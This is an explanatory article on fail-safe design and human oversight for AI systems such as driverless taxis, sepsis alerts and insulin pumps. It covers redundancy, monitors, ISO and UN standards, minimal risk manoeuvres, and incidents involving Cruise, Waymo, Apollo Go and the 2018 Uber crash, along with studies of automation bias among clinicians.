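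A common device for self-diagnosis is a watchdog, a small circuit that normally receives a signal from the main computer many times a second and takes action if the signal stops. Software can also compare readings that should agree. If the wheels are turning but the camera picture has not changed for a second, the camera has probably frozen.

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, uses the term "fault tolerant time interval" for the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazard if nothing intervenes. The system must detect the fault and respond within this interval. For a car that drifts sideways at one metre per second with half a metre to spare in its lane, the interval is half a second, while for a sepsis alert it is much longer.

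These checks detect broken parts, but not a learned model's mistakes when every part is working. An insulin pump has a similar weakness if its sensor drifts but still sends plausible values, because nothing then triggers a return to the preset dose.

### Redundancy and common causes

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. Suppose a taxi has two computers, either of which can bring it to a safe stop, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. On a one-hour trip, the chance that both fail seems to be 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million.

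That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Both computers may share a power supply, overheat in the same compartment or contain the same bug. Engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, the share of each component's failures that also disables the other. With a beta factor of 5 percent:

- Failures from a common cause: 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶
- Two separate failures: (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 0.9 × 10⁻⁸
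- Total: about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 200,000

The pair is therefore about 500 times more likely to fail than the simple calculation gives. A third identical computer would barely help, because almost all of the risk comes from common causes, which another copy would not reduce. To bring the probability of a common-cause failure down to 10⁻⁸, the manufacturer would have to cut the share of failures with a common cause from 5 percent to 0.01 percent. Separate power supplies, separate locations and software from different teams are usually a better use of money than more copies.

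Common causes of failure are harder to find in learned models. Two pedestrian detectors trained on the same photographs may well have the same blind spots, even if their internal designs differ. Engineers can at least count the errors the detectors share. Suppose each detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians. If the misses were independent, they would both miss only about one pedestrian. If tests show that both miss the same 30, adding the second detector cuts the misses by 70 percent instead of 99 percent. This count applies only to the test conditions, and the overlap could be larger in fog.

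### A simple checker for a complex model

A second component can check the first instead of duplicating it. In this arrangement, which engineers call doer/checker, a complex model proposes an action and a much simpler program allows or blocks it. In the taxi, a learned planner might choose the path and speed, while the checker calculates whether the car could still stop before the nearest object ahead. At 30 kilometres an hour (8.33 metres per second), with braking of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.25 seconds, the car needs about 7.9 metres to stop (8.33²/(2 × 6) + 8.33 × 0.25). If an object is closer than that, the checker brakes, whatever the planner proposed.

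The checker might be a few hundred lines long, so engineers can review every line and test it thoroughly, which nobody can do with the planner. ISO 26262 allows the manufacturer to apply the strictest requirements to the checker and ordinary quality control to the planner, if the two are sufficiently independent and the checker can prevent the hazard alone.

The weak point is usually the checker's independence from the planner. The checker needs the distance to the nearest object, and if it gets that distance from the same learned detector as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian the detector misses. It could use unprocessed lidar readings instead, but then it may brake for steam or for an attacker's false signals.

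A checker can only enforce limits that somebody can write down. This works well for an insulin pump, where a program can refuse any dose above a fixed hourly maximum. It works less well for the sepsis alert, because if a simple rule could reliably identify wrong sepsis scores, the hospital could use that rule instead of the model.

### Refusing to answer

When no simple rule can separate right answers from wrong ones, a monitor can estimate which inputs the model is likely to get wrong, and the system can be designed not to act on the model's answers to those inputs. Suppose a taxi's model makes 500 errors in 10,000 difficult situations. A monitor flags 1,000 of these situations, which include 350 of the errors, and the taxi stops in each flagged situation.

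| | All cases | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Error rate | 5% | 35% | 1.7% |

The error rate in the cases where the taxi carries on falls from 5 to 1.7 percent, but the taxi also stops 650 times in situations that the model would have handled correctly.

The monitor causes 1,000 stops to prevent 350 errors, so it reduces the overall danger only if a stop is less than 35 percent as dangerous as an error. On a quiet street, a stop usually causes a delay of a few seconds. In the middle lane of a motorway, a stop could well be more dangerous than a typical error. There, the monitor should require stronger evidence before stopping the car than it does on a side street, or slow the car down instead.

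The simplest way for a monitor to detect unfamiliar inputs is to check the model's confidence, but neural networks often assign high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data. Another method measures how far the input lies from the training examples, using the numbers the network computes internally. A third runs several models and checks whether their outputs differ. All three detect a wildly different input, such as a picture of a kitchen given to a driving system, more easily than a small but important difference, such as a child dressed as a traffic cone. A monitor's published detection rate therefore depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the researchers tested.

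A model can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong. A taxi may be able to drive safely past a circus elephant, which it has never seen before, and then misjudge an ordinary cyclist. The monitor stops the taxi needlessly for the elephant and misses the error with the cyclist, which is among the 150 that it lets through.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego designed COMPOSER, a sepsis model, to withhold its score and report a case as indeterminate when a patient's data differ too much from stored examples. In the team's 2024 before-and-after study of two emergency departments, deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after COMPOSER went live. The study evaluated the whole alert, so it cannot show how much withholding scores contributed.

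A hospital should also check which patients the system refuses to score. If most of them have suppressed immune systems, that group has in effect lost the alert. The screen must distinguish "no score" from "low score", or a busy nurse may mistake a refusal for a low score.

### What the standards ask of learned components

ISO 26262 rates hazards caused by malfunctions by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could control it. Each hazard gets a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The hazards of a driverless taxi are likely to be rated high, because nobody on board can correct its mistakes. At level D, the standard's target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The pair of computers with a beta factor of 5 percent would fail at 500 times that rate if all their failures were of this kind.

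ISO 26262 requires a disciplined process for developing software, with written requirements, reviews and tests, rather than a maximum failure rate. The process includes measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. These methods suit code that people write line by line. A neural network's code mostly repeats the same few multiplications and additions millions of times, so a single photograph can exercise nearly every line. What the network has learned is stored in its numerical parameters, so even complete code coverage is almost no evidence of whether it recognises pedestrians.

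ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses this gap for road vehicles. It covers errors caused by faults and errors caused by a model's limited abilities, so it connects ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults, with ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that occur without a fault. A manufacturer starts from a safety requirement for the whole car, such as not hitting pedestrians, and derives measurable requirements for the AI component and its training data. It then analyses why the model might still give wrong outputs, adds protections such as monitors and redundant sensors, and keeps checking the model while it is in use. The document sets no general limit on a detector's error rate, so the manufacturer must justify its own.

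ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, covers AI in safety functions across all industries. It combines two questions. One is how AI is used. The highest usage level is for AI that makes decisions within a safety-related system, and lower levels are for AI that only helps engineers develop such a system, or that cannot affect safety at all. The other question is how far existing methods can show that the technology is safe:

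- **Class I:** engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to it.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other properties and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** engineers cannot identify such properties and methods.

A learned pedestrian detector that controls the brakes would be at the highest usage level and, at best, in Class II. A program that only chooses which taxi to send to a customer could be at the lowest level, provided that it cannot affect the driving software. The report also describes architectures that limit reliance on the AI, including a supervisor that keeps the AI's outputs within safe bounds and a conventional backup. The practical approach to a Class III model is to design the system so that safety doesn't depend on it.

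TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements that a company could claim to meet. ISO and IEC planned the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series as its successor, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional, because a publicly available specification (PAS) normally lasts three years before ISO must renew, replace or withdraw it, and ISO can renew it only once.

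### The rules on stopping safely

Article 15 of the AI Act mentions fail-safe design in a single sentence, which says providers may achieve robustness through redundancy that "may include backup or fail-safe plans". These methods are optional, but providers must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The vendor of a sepsis alert could therefore leave out a backup, but would have to explain to its notified body how an alert that can fail without anyone noticing meets that duty.

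The EU's vehicle rules are more specific. A driverless car that reaches the edge of its operational design domain, or can no longer drive, must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. This ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC), which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The Regulation covers the whole sequence:

1. The car signals its intention to passengers and other road users, for example with its hazard lights.
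2. It slows down, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may brake harder after a severe failure.
3. It comes to a standstill in the "safest possible place", taking traffic and the road into account.
4. It leaves the MRC only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone.

The braking limit protects standing passengers and gives following drivers time to react. "Safest possible place" is harder to test because it depends on what the car can still do. A car with failed steering may have nowhere better to stop than its own lane, but one that has only lost its network connection could probably reach a side street.

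In March 2026 the European Commission added more detail for cars that park themselves. Such a car must go directly to the minimal risk condition (MRC) if it detects damage or misuse. It need not do so if a brief positioning error makes it seem to have left the car park, since stopping would then be needless.

The UN's 2026 texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". In one of the last amendments to the global regulation, recorded by UNECE, the drafters proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table. The new term is weaker, since a mitigated risk is lower than it would have been but not necessarily the lowest possible. The definition of the older term "minimal risk condition" had also changed. In *Minimal risk condition*, a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, the January 2020 definition refers to a state in which the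 likelihood of a collision is "minimised". By June 2020, the definition had changed to a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash.

The UN rules state when a car must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in its lane to driving to the nearest parking space. These end states carry very different risks, and a manufacturer could cite the guidance to support either.

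A reporting gap makes this worse. In April 2026 the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International pointed out that the draft required manufacturers to report when a car failed to reach the condition, but not when it reached it in an unsafe place, according to a document recorded by UNECE. A manufacturer would not have had to report a car that reached the condition by stopping on a level crossing, for example. The draft also did not define an unsafe place.

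Several questions were still open when the UN's expert group met in Sydney in October 2026. The United Kingdom listed how to define the condition, how to assess its risks, whether the driving system should switch off afterwards, and what the manufacturer must then record and report. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK also noted that the texts have no provision for reactivating the system once a fault has cleared. The EU's older Regulation has such a rule.

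Standards do not fill all of these gaps. A draft standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, listed by BSI, covers the car's behaviour from the start of the manoeuvre until the car has stopped. It does not cover how the car detects a failure or decides to begin the manoeuvre.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Two events in San Francisco show that "when in doubt, stop" is an incomplete safety rule for a driverless car. In the first, the problem was that the car moved again after stopping.

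On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, and came to a stop on top of her. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7 miles an hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

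Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to clear the lane after a minor collision of that kind, so the error triggered a pull-over that was meant as a safety manoeuvre. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

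It is doubtful whether the EU's rules would have prevented the second movement. After a crash, the car must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may not resume normal operation until it has been confirmed safe. But pulling over is arguably part of that manoeuvre rather than a return to normal operation. Even if the restriction on resuming applied, the Regulation accepts the car's own checks as confirmation, and the car could pass them without detecting a person underneath it.

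A stricter rule would keep the car stationary after any contact with a person, or with something it cannot identify, until a sensor or a human has checked underneath. Some cars would then block a lane after trivial bumps. That disruption seems acceptable because collisions are rare and a wrong decision to move can kill. The disruption would be much greater if the same caution applied to every situation the car could not interpret.

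### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut also caused a surge in requests for confirmation, and the backlog left some cars waiting in the road. Waymo later paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

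Waymo told California's regulator that 829 of its cars were in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage between noon and 11 p.m., and that a car waits until an assistant has dealt with its request. According to Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which averages about two for every car in the area.

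Each car stopped because it was unsure, not because it had broken down in the usual sense. That was reasonable for one car at one junction, but the same cause made hundreds of cars unsure at the same time. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. At 1,000 requests an hour, a car rarely waits long. At 1,500, the queue grows by 300 every hour, and a car that joins it after two hours waits half an hour. Cars stuck in a junction also hold up other cars, which may then send requests too.

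San Francisco reported three events in which the stalled cars directly affected the fire department's response. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo's representative told the regulator of a "small number of instances". KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer. The hotline was meant for this problem, but it became overloaded for the same reason as the assistants.

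In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that a stop should have to meet a minimum standard to count as a minimal risk condition. He would classify a car by what it does while it waits for help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition, it deserves to be called Level 4. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably Level 3, the level for systems that may need a person to take over.

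A minimum requirement for where a car may stop would be better than the UN's proposed guidance, which accepts a stop in the lane even if the car could have gone further. The requirement would need an exception for cars that physically cannot move. Most of the taxis that stalled in San Francisco apparently could move, so the requirement would have made them clear the junction and wait at the kerb.

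Philip Koopman, whose work with Michael Wagner on safety targets was cited earlier, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo said it would update its emergency procedures and send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. That information should help in the next power cut but may not help in other kinds of disaster. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, in which case adding more assistants would not help.

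### Fleet-wide stalls in 2026

In the largest stall reported in 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March. The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese press account, attributes the stall to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy of stopping on the spot. It reports that several other vehicles ran into the stopped taxis and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The lost-connection explanation remains unconfirmed because Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

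If this explanation is correct, the fail-safe response worked as designed in every car but was still wrong for the city. The calculation for two computers also applies to a fleet. If each of 1,000 taxis independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in any hour, the city would see one stopped taxi about every ten hours and practically never see 100 at once. If the taxis share a network connection, 100 simultaneous stops become about as likely as a single network failure.

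The failure also affected other companies, because China suspended new robotaxi licences and barred operators from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Authorisations were back in force by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan in early August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

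A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June, requires the car to carry out a reasonable strategy with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, 凤凰网科技 reports. The rule could define "reasonable" more strictly, since a manufacturer might argue that stopping on an elevated road qualifies.

In one of two smaller Waymo stalls in San Francisco, dozens of cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio after the fireworks on 4 July. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A plan to wait safely needs an energy reserve, because a car with a flat battery cannot move aside for an ambulance.

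On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that one car still blocked a flooded junction and that water disabled another. Far fewer cars were stranded than in the December power cut. The floods may have been easier to deal with, but taking cars off the road early is a fallback that takes effect before any single car is in trouble.

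Regulators have begun to consider failures that affect a whole fleet. At the October meeting, the European Commission proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for such failures, and the United Kingdom suggested possible requirements for how a car should perform when the remote support it expects does not arrive. Both proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs lists, are at an early stage. An authority could already test for the problem in simulation by cutting the connection to several hundred cars spread over a real city map, including its tunnels and bridges, and counting how many clear the traffic lanes within five minutes and how many routes to hospitals stay open.

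## Human override and human fallback

Many of the Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco were waiting for a person to respond. Plans for AI failures often make a person the final fallback, which lawmakers call human oversight. The term covers four different jobs, and someone who can do one may be unable to do another.

### Four jobs for a person

A person can stop a system, for example by pressing a button that makes the taxi pull over. A person can also reject its output, as when a doctor treats a patient whom the sepsis alert scored as low-risk. Taking over the task is much harder, because the driver then has to steer, or the nurse has to look for sepsis unaided. A person can also advise the system from a distance while it keeps working, as when a remote operator tells the taxi which side of a parked fire engine to pass.

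The OECD's principle covers overriding a system either by stopping it or by rejecting its output. The OECD's background note adds that this should happen "by human interaction", a phrase missing from the principle. An automatic shutdown might therefore comply with the principle's text but not with the note. The principle does not require that anyone be able to take over the system's task.

Article 14 of the AI Act is more detailed. In the amended text, as the European Commission's *Article 14* gives it, providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

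- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 does not require anyone to take over the task either. A stop button for a sepsis alert can comply with Article 14, but using it is safe only if the ward's staff can find sepsis without the alert.

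The rules for vehicles depend on whether the car has a driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane without help at up to 130 kilometres an hour, on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver must be ready to take over on demand. In a driverless taxi nobody has that duty, and the European Commission's 2022 rules forbid on-board and remote operators from driving it.

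| Job | OECD Principle 1.4 | AI Act, Article 14 | Car with a driver on standby (UN Regulation 157) | Driverless taxi (EU rules of 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Yes, "as appropriate" | Yes, into a safe state | Driver can switch it off | Operator may order a stop |
| Reject its output | Yes, "as appropriate" | Yes | Driver can steer or brake | Operator need not confirm a proposed manoeuvre |
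| Take over its task | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required on demand | Operator may not drive |
| Advise it from afar | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not provided for | Allowed |

### "A person can step in, therefore the system is safe"

Companies often base a safety claim on one of these jobs. The argument has five premises:

1. A person will notice when the system goes wrong.
2. The person will understand what is wrong.
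3. There will be time to act.
4. The person has the skill to act well.
5. The person has the means, such as a working control and the authority to use it.
6. The system is therefore safe, even if it makes mistakes.

All five premises have to hold on the same occasion. If each holds 95 percent of the time when the ones before it do, all five hold only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

### The Uber test car of 2018

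On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 miles an hour, with an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to step in if necessary.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation already exceeded the limits Uber had set for the system's braking. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to do that. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the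 impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

At 45 miles an hour (20 metres per second), a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 60 metres to stop. The operator looked up about one second before impact, when the car was some 20 metres away and could no longer stop in time. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. It also ruled out inexperience, fatigue and ignorance of the system as factors. The operator had the skill, the time and the controls to intervene, but she was not watching the road.

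The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also described such long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people tend to stop watching a machine that rarely requires their intervention. It found that Uber had not recognised this risk or taken effective measures against it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reports that the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash. These decisions left one person's attention as the last protection against a fault that Uber expected in its unfinished software.

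Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. A company can make and test such a change, but an instruction to stay alert is very hard to enforce. Today's driverless taxis have no operator on board to get distracted, but distraction remains a problem in driver assistance systems, where the driver is the only monitor.

### Ten seconds at 130 kilometres an hour

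UN Regulation 157 requires the car to ask the driver to take over when it reaches a limit. This request, called a transition demand, combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. The car keeps driving in the meantime and must strengthen the warning after four seconds at most. If the driver does not respond, the car begins an automatic stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure.

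At 130 kilometres an hour (36.1 metres per second), a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres, so the car stops more than half a kilometre after the takeover demand. The ten-second delay is tolerable only because the car must still be able to drive itself during that time, a safeguard Uber's operator did not have.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control from an automated system. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on handovers, defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which the mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual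 studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when occupied with a demanding activity, such as a mental task. Much of the evidence comes from simulators, and results in real cars could differ substantially.

The average takeover time doesn't show how many drivers are slow, because takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of drivers who need much more time than most. Suppose the median is 2.5 seconds and the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data, with a σ of 0.6. The mean is then 3 seconds, but about one driver in 100 takes more than ten. With a symmetrical bell curve of the same mean and spread, it would be about one in 5,000. If cars stop automatically when the driver takes more than ten seconds, a fleet with 100,000 handovers a day would have about 1,000 stops a day under the lognormal distribution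 and 20 under the bell curve.

A driver's first input also does not show that the driver understands the traffic. Someone who has been watching a film can turn the wheel within two seconds and still not know about a motorcycle alongside. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when they have more time than they need, but worse when the period is unnecessarily long. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin, which would help slow drivers if the car can identify them.

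UN Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't detect them, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep just after giving both signs could therefore remain asleep for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, and at full speed the car would travel two kilometres before then.

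For cars that can drive themselves or be driven manually, the European Commission's 2022 rules allow control to pass between the person and the system only when the car is standing still. This works for a taxi or a delivery van, but it would make little sense for a car that drives itself on motorways and needs its driver to take over at the exit.

### Proposals of October 2026 for handing back control

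The UN's 2026 texts on driverless cars, which are not yet in force as UN Regulation 185, also allow systems that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a set of changes to the handover rules for the expert group's October meeting in Sydney. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, the main ones are:

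- If there is too little time for a safe handover, the car must not attempt one and must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.
- When a handover starts, the car must suspend films and other activities that it offers only while it is driving itself.
- The person must be in a position to operate the controls and must have responded appropriately to the handover. The test of where the person is looking would become more flexible, accepting several areas relevant to driving instead of a single one.
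- The car must reduce its own control gradually as the person takes over, and may increase it again if the result is unsafe.
- If the person is not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the car must cancel a handover that it started and fall back to a mitigated risk condition. It must also explain why.

Another proposal corrects a sentence that could be read as requiring the car to start a handover whenever someone asks. With the correction, a car that needs no fallback user would start a handover only if the person was available to drive, so it would not hand control to a passenger who woke up confused and pressed the button.

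These proposals are an improvement because they make the car check the premises of the argument before relying on them. During the gradual transfer, however, the driver and the car share the steering, and the driver may not know how much the car is still contributing and may correct too much or too little. Testers should measure this with ordinary drivers as well as the manufacturer's own. The working group that will develop the rules further first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

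### Wrong advice to clinicians

A doctor usually has more than ten seconds to consider an AI's suggestion, but may not realise that it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80 percent of the images when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did so for 82 and 46 percent.

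The wrong suggestions came after a run of correct ones, which probably increased the readers' trust. They were also far more common than a hospital would accept from a real product, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that a suggestion can lead experts to judgments they would not otherwise make, but it does not show how often this happens in clinics.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a larger study the same year that included a comparison without AI. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73 percent correctly. With advice from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell to 62 percent. Adding pictures that highlighted what the model had relied on raised accuracy only to 64 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these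 pictures showed that the model had relied on the wrong part of the X-ray, but most clinicians still didn't correct for it.

Training people about AI does not reliably solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from a language model. For a randomly assigned half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

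Article 14 requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias, but doctors can know about the bias and still be subject to it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also examine the uneven division of responsibility between providers and the organisations that use their systems. A vendor might comply by putting a warning in the manual and on the screen of its sepsis alert. But the hospital largely determines whether a doctor has time to doubt a score, because it decides how many patients each doctor sees in a night.

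### Skills that fade

People also lose skills that they no longer practise. The best-known evidence from medical AI comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight polyps on the screen during examinations. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres adopted it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

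The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But the study was observational, and the patients may have differed or the centres may have become busier. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill, and the doctors could instead have become less attentive because they were used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The result is a reason to look for the same effect elsewhere, but it does not prove that AI causes it.

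If such losses are real, they weaken any fallback plan in which people take over. A hospital may have measured how well its staff detected sepsis before it bought a sepsis alert, and used that figure in its outage plan. If staff caught 80 percent of cases in time then, and that figure fell in the same proportion as adenoma detection did in Poland, they would now catch 63 percent. In a week-long outage with 20 cases of sepsis, seven patients would go without early treatment instead of four. No one has shown that sepsis detection declines like this, but if it did, the hospital would not see the decline in its normal results while the alert was working. Nurses trained after the alert was introduced may never have learned to detect sepsis without it.

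The obvious remedy is to measure staff performance without the alert again. A hospital would need about 140 cases to have a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent. Withholding the alert from that many patients would be hard to defend, so simulated cases are a better test. They would also give staff practice. Pilots use simulators for much the same reason, since they must be able to land when the automation fails.

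### What remote staff can do

Unlike the operator of the Uber test car, a passenger in a driverless taxi may have no steering wheel or brake, and the only other person with any control over the car may be in an office many kilometres away. The UN's draft Regulation 185 refers to "remote" functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*.

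In a paper for the October meeting, the United Kingdom sorted remote support into four categories. Remote termination disables the driving features until somebody lifts the order. In remote fleet management, staff observe the cars but do not drive them. In remote assistance, staff give the system information while it continues to drive. In remote driving, a person drives the car from a distance. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises these categories.

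Remote driving depends on every premise of the argument and adds a delay. If sending the picture and the command takes 0.3 seconds in total, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels another 4 metres before the operator's braking takes effect, on top of the distance it covers during the operator's reaction time. The connection also has to last for the whole drive. Remote assistance tolerates delays better, because the car can wait and still avoids collisions itself. However, the assistant usually sees the street through the car's own cameras. If those cameras cannot show a person lying under the car, an assistant who approves a move will make the same mistake as the software.

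The categories can be hard to separate in practice. When a remote assistant confirms that a taxi may cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, the car steers and brakes, but the person has made the most important decision. Proposed guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs uses "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" interchangeably to mean support for tactical decisions while the system performs the entire driving task. It leaves open who is at fault if the assistant is wrong.

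The United Kingdom proposed agreeing on the categories and definitions first, without new requirements. This is slow but sensible, because a limit on how many cars one person may supervise would mean something different for a remote assistant than for a remote driver. The US regulator is also considering adding a chapter on remote assistance to its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027.

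### What people catch that monitors miss

One can accept most of this evidence and still defend human review, because a person may know things that never reach the system, while an automatic monitor detects the kinds of failure its designers prepared it for. In the University of Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model, clinicians gave timely antibiotics to about 60 percent of the patients with sepsis whom the model had missed. Nurses' complaints, rather than a software check, led the university to switch off the alerts in 2020.

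In both cases, the clinicians had examined the patients themselves, whereas the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the suggestion together with the image. This is another common-cause problem, because the model's error can lead the doctor to make the same one. If a model is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, a doctor working alone is wrong in 20, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one case in 100. If the doctor instead goes along with four out of five of the model's errors, roughly as the least experienced radiologists did, both will be wrong in four cases in 100, and the doctor will catch only one of the model's five errors.

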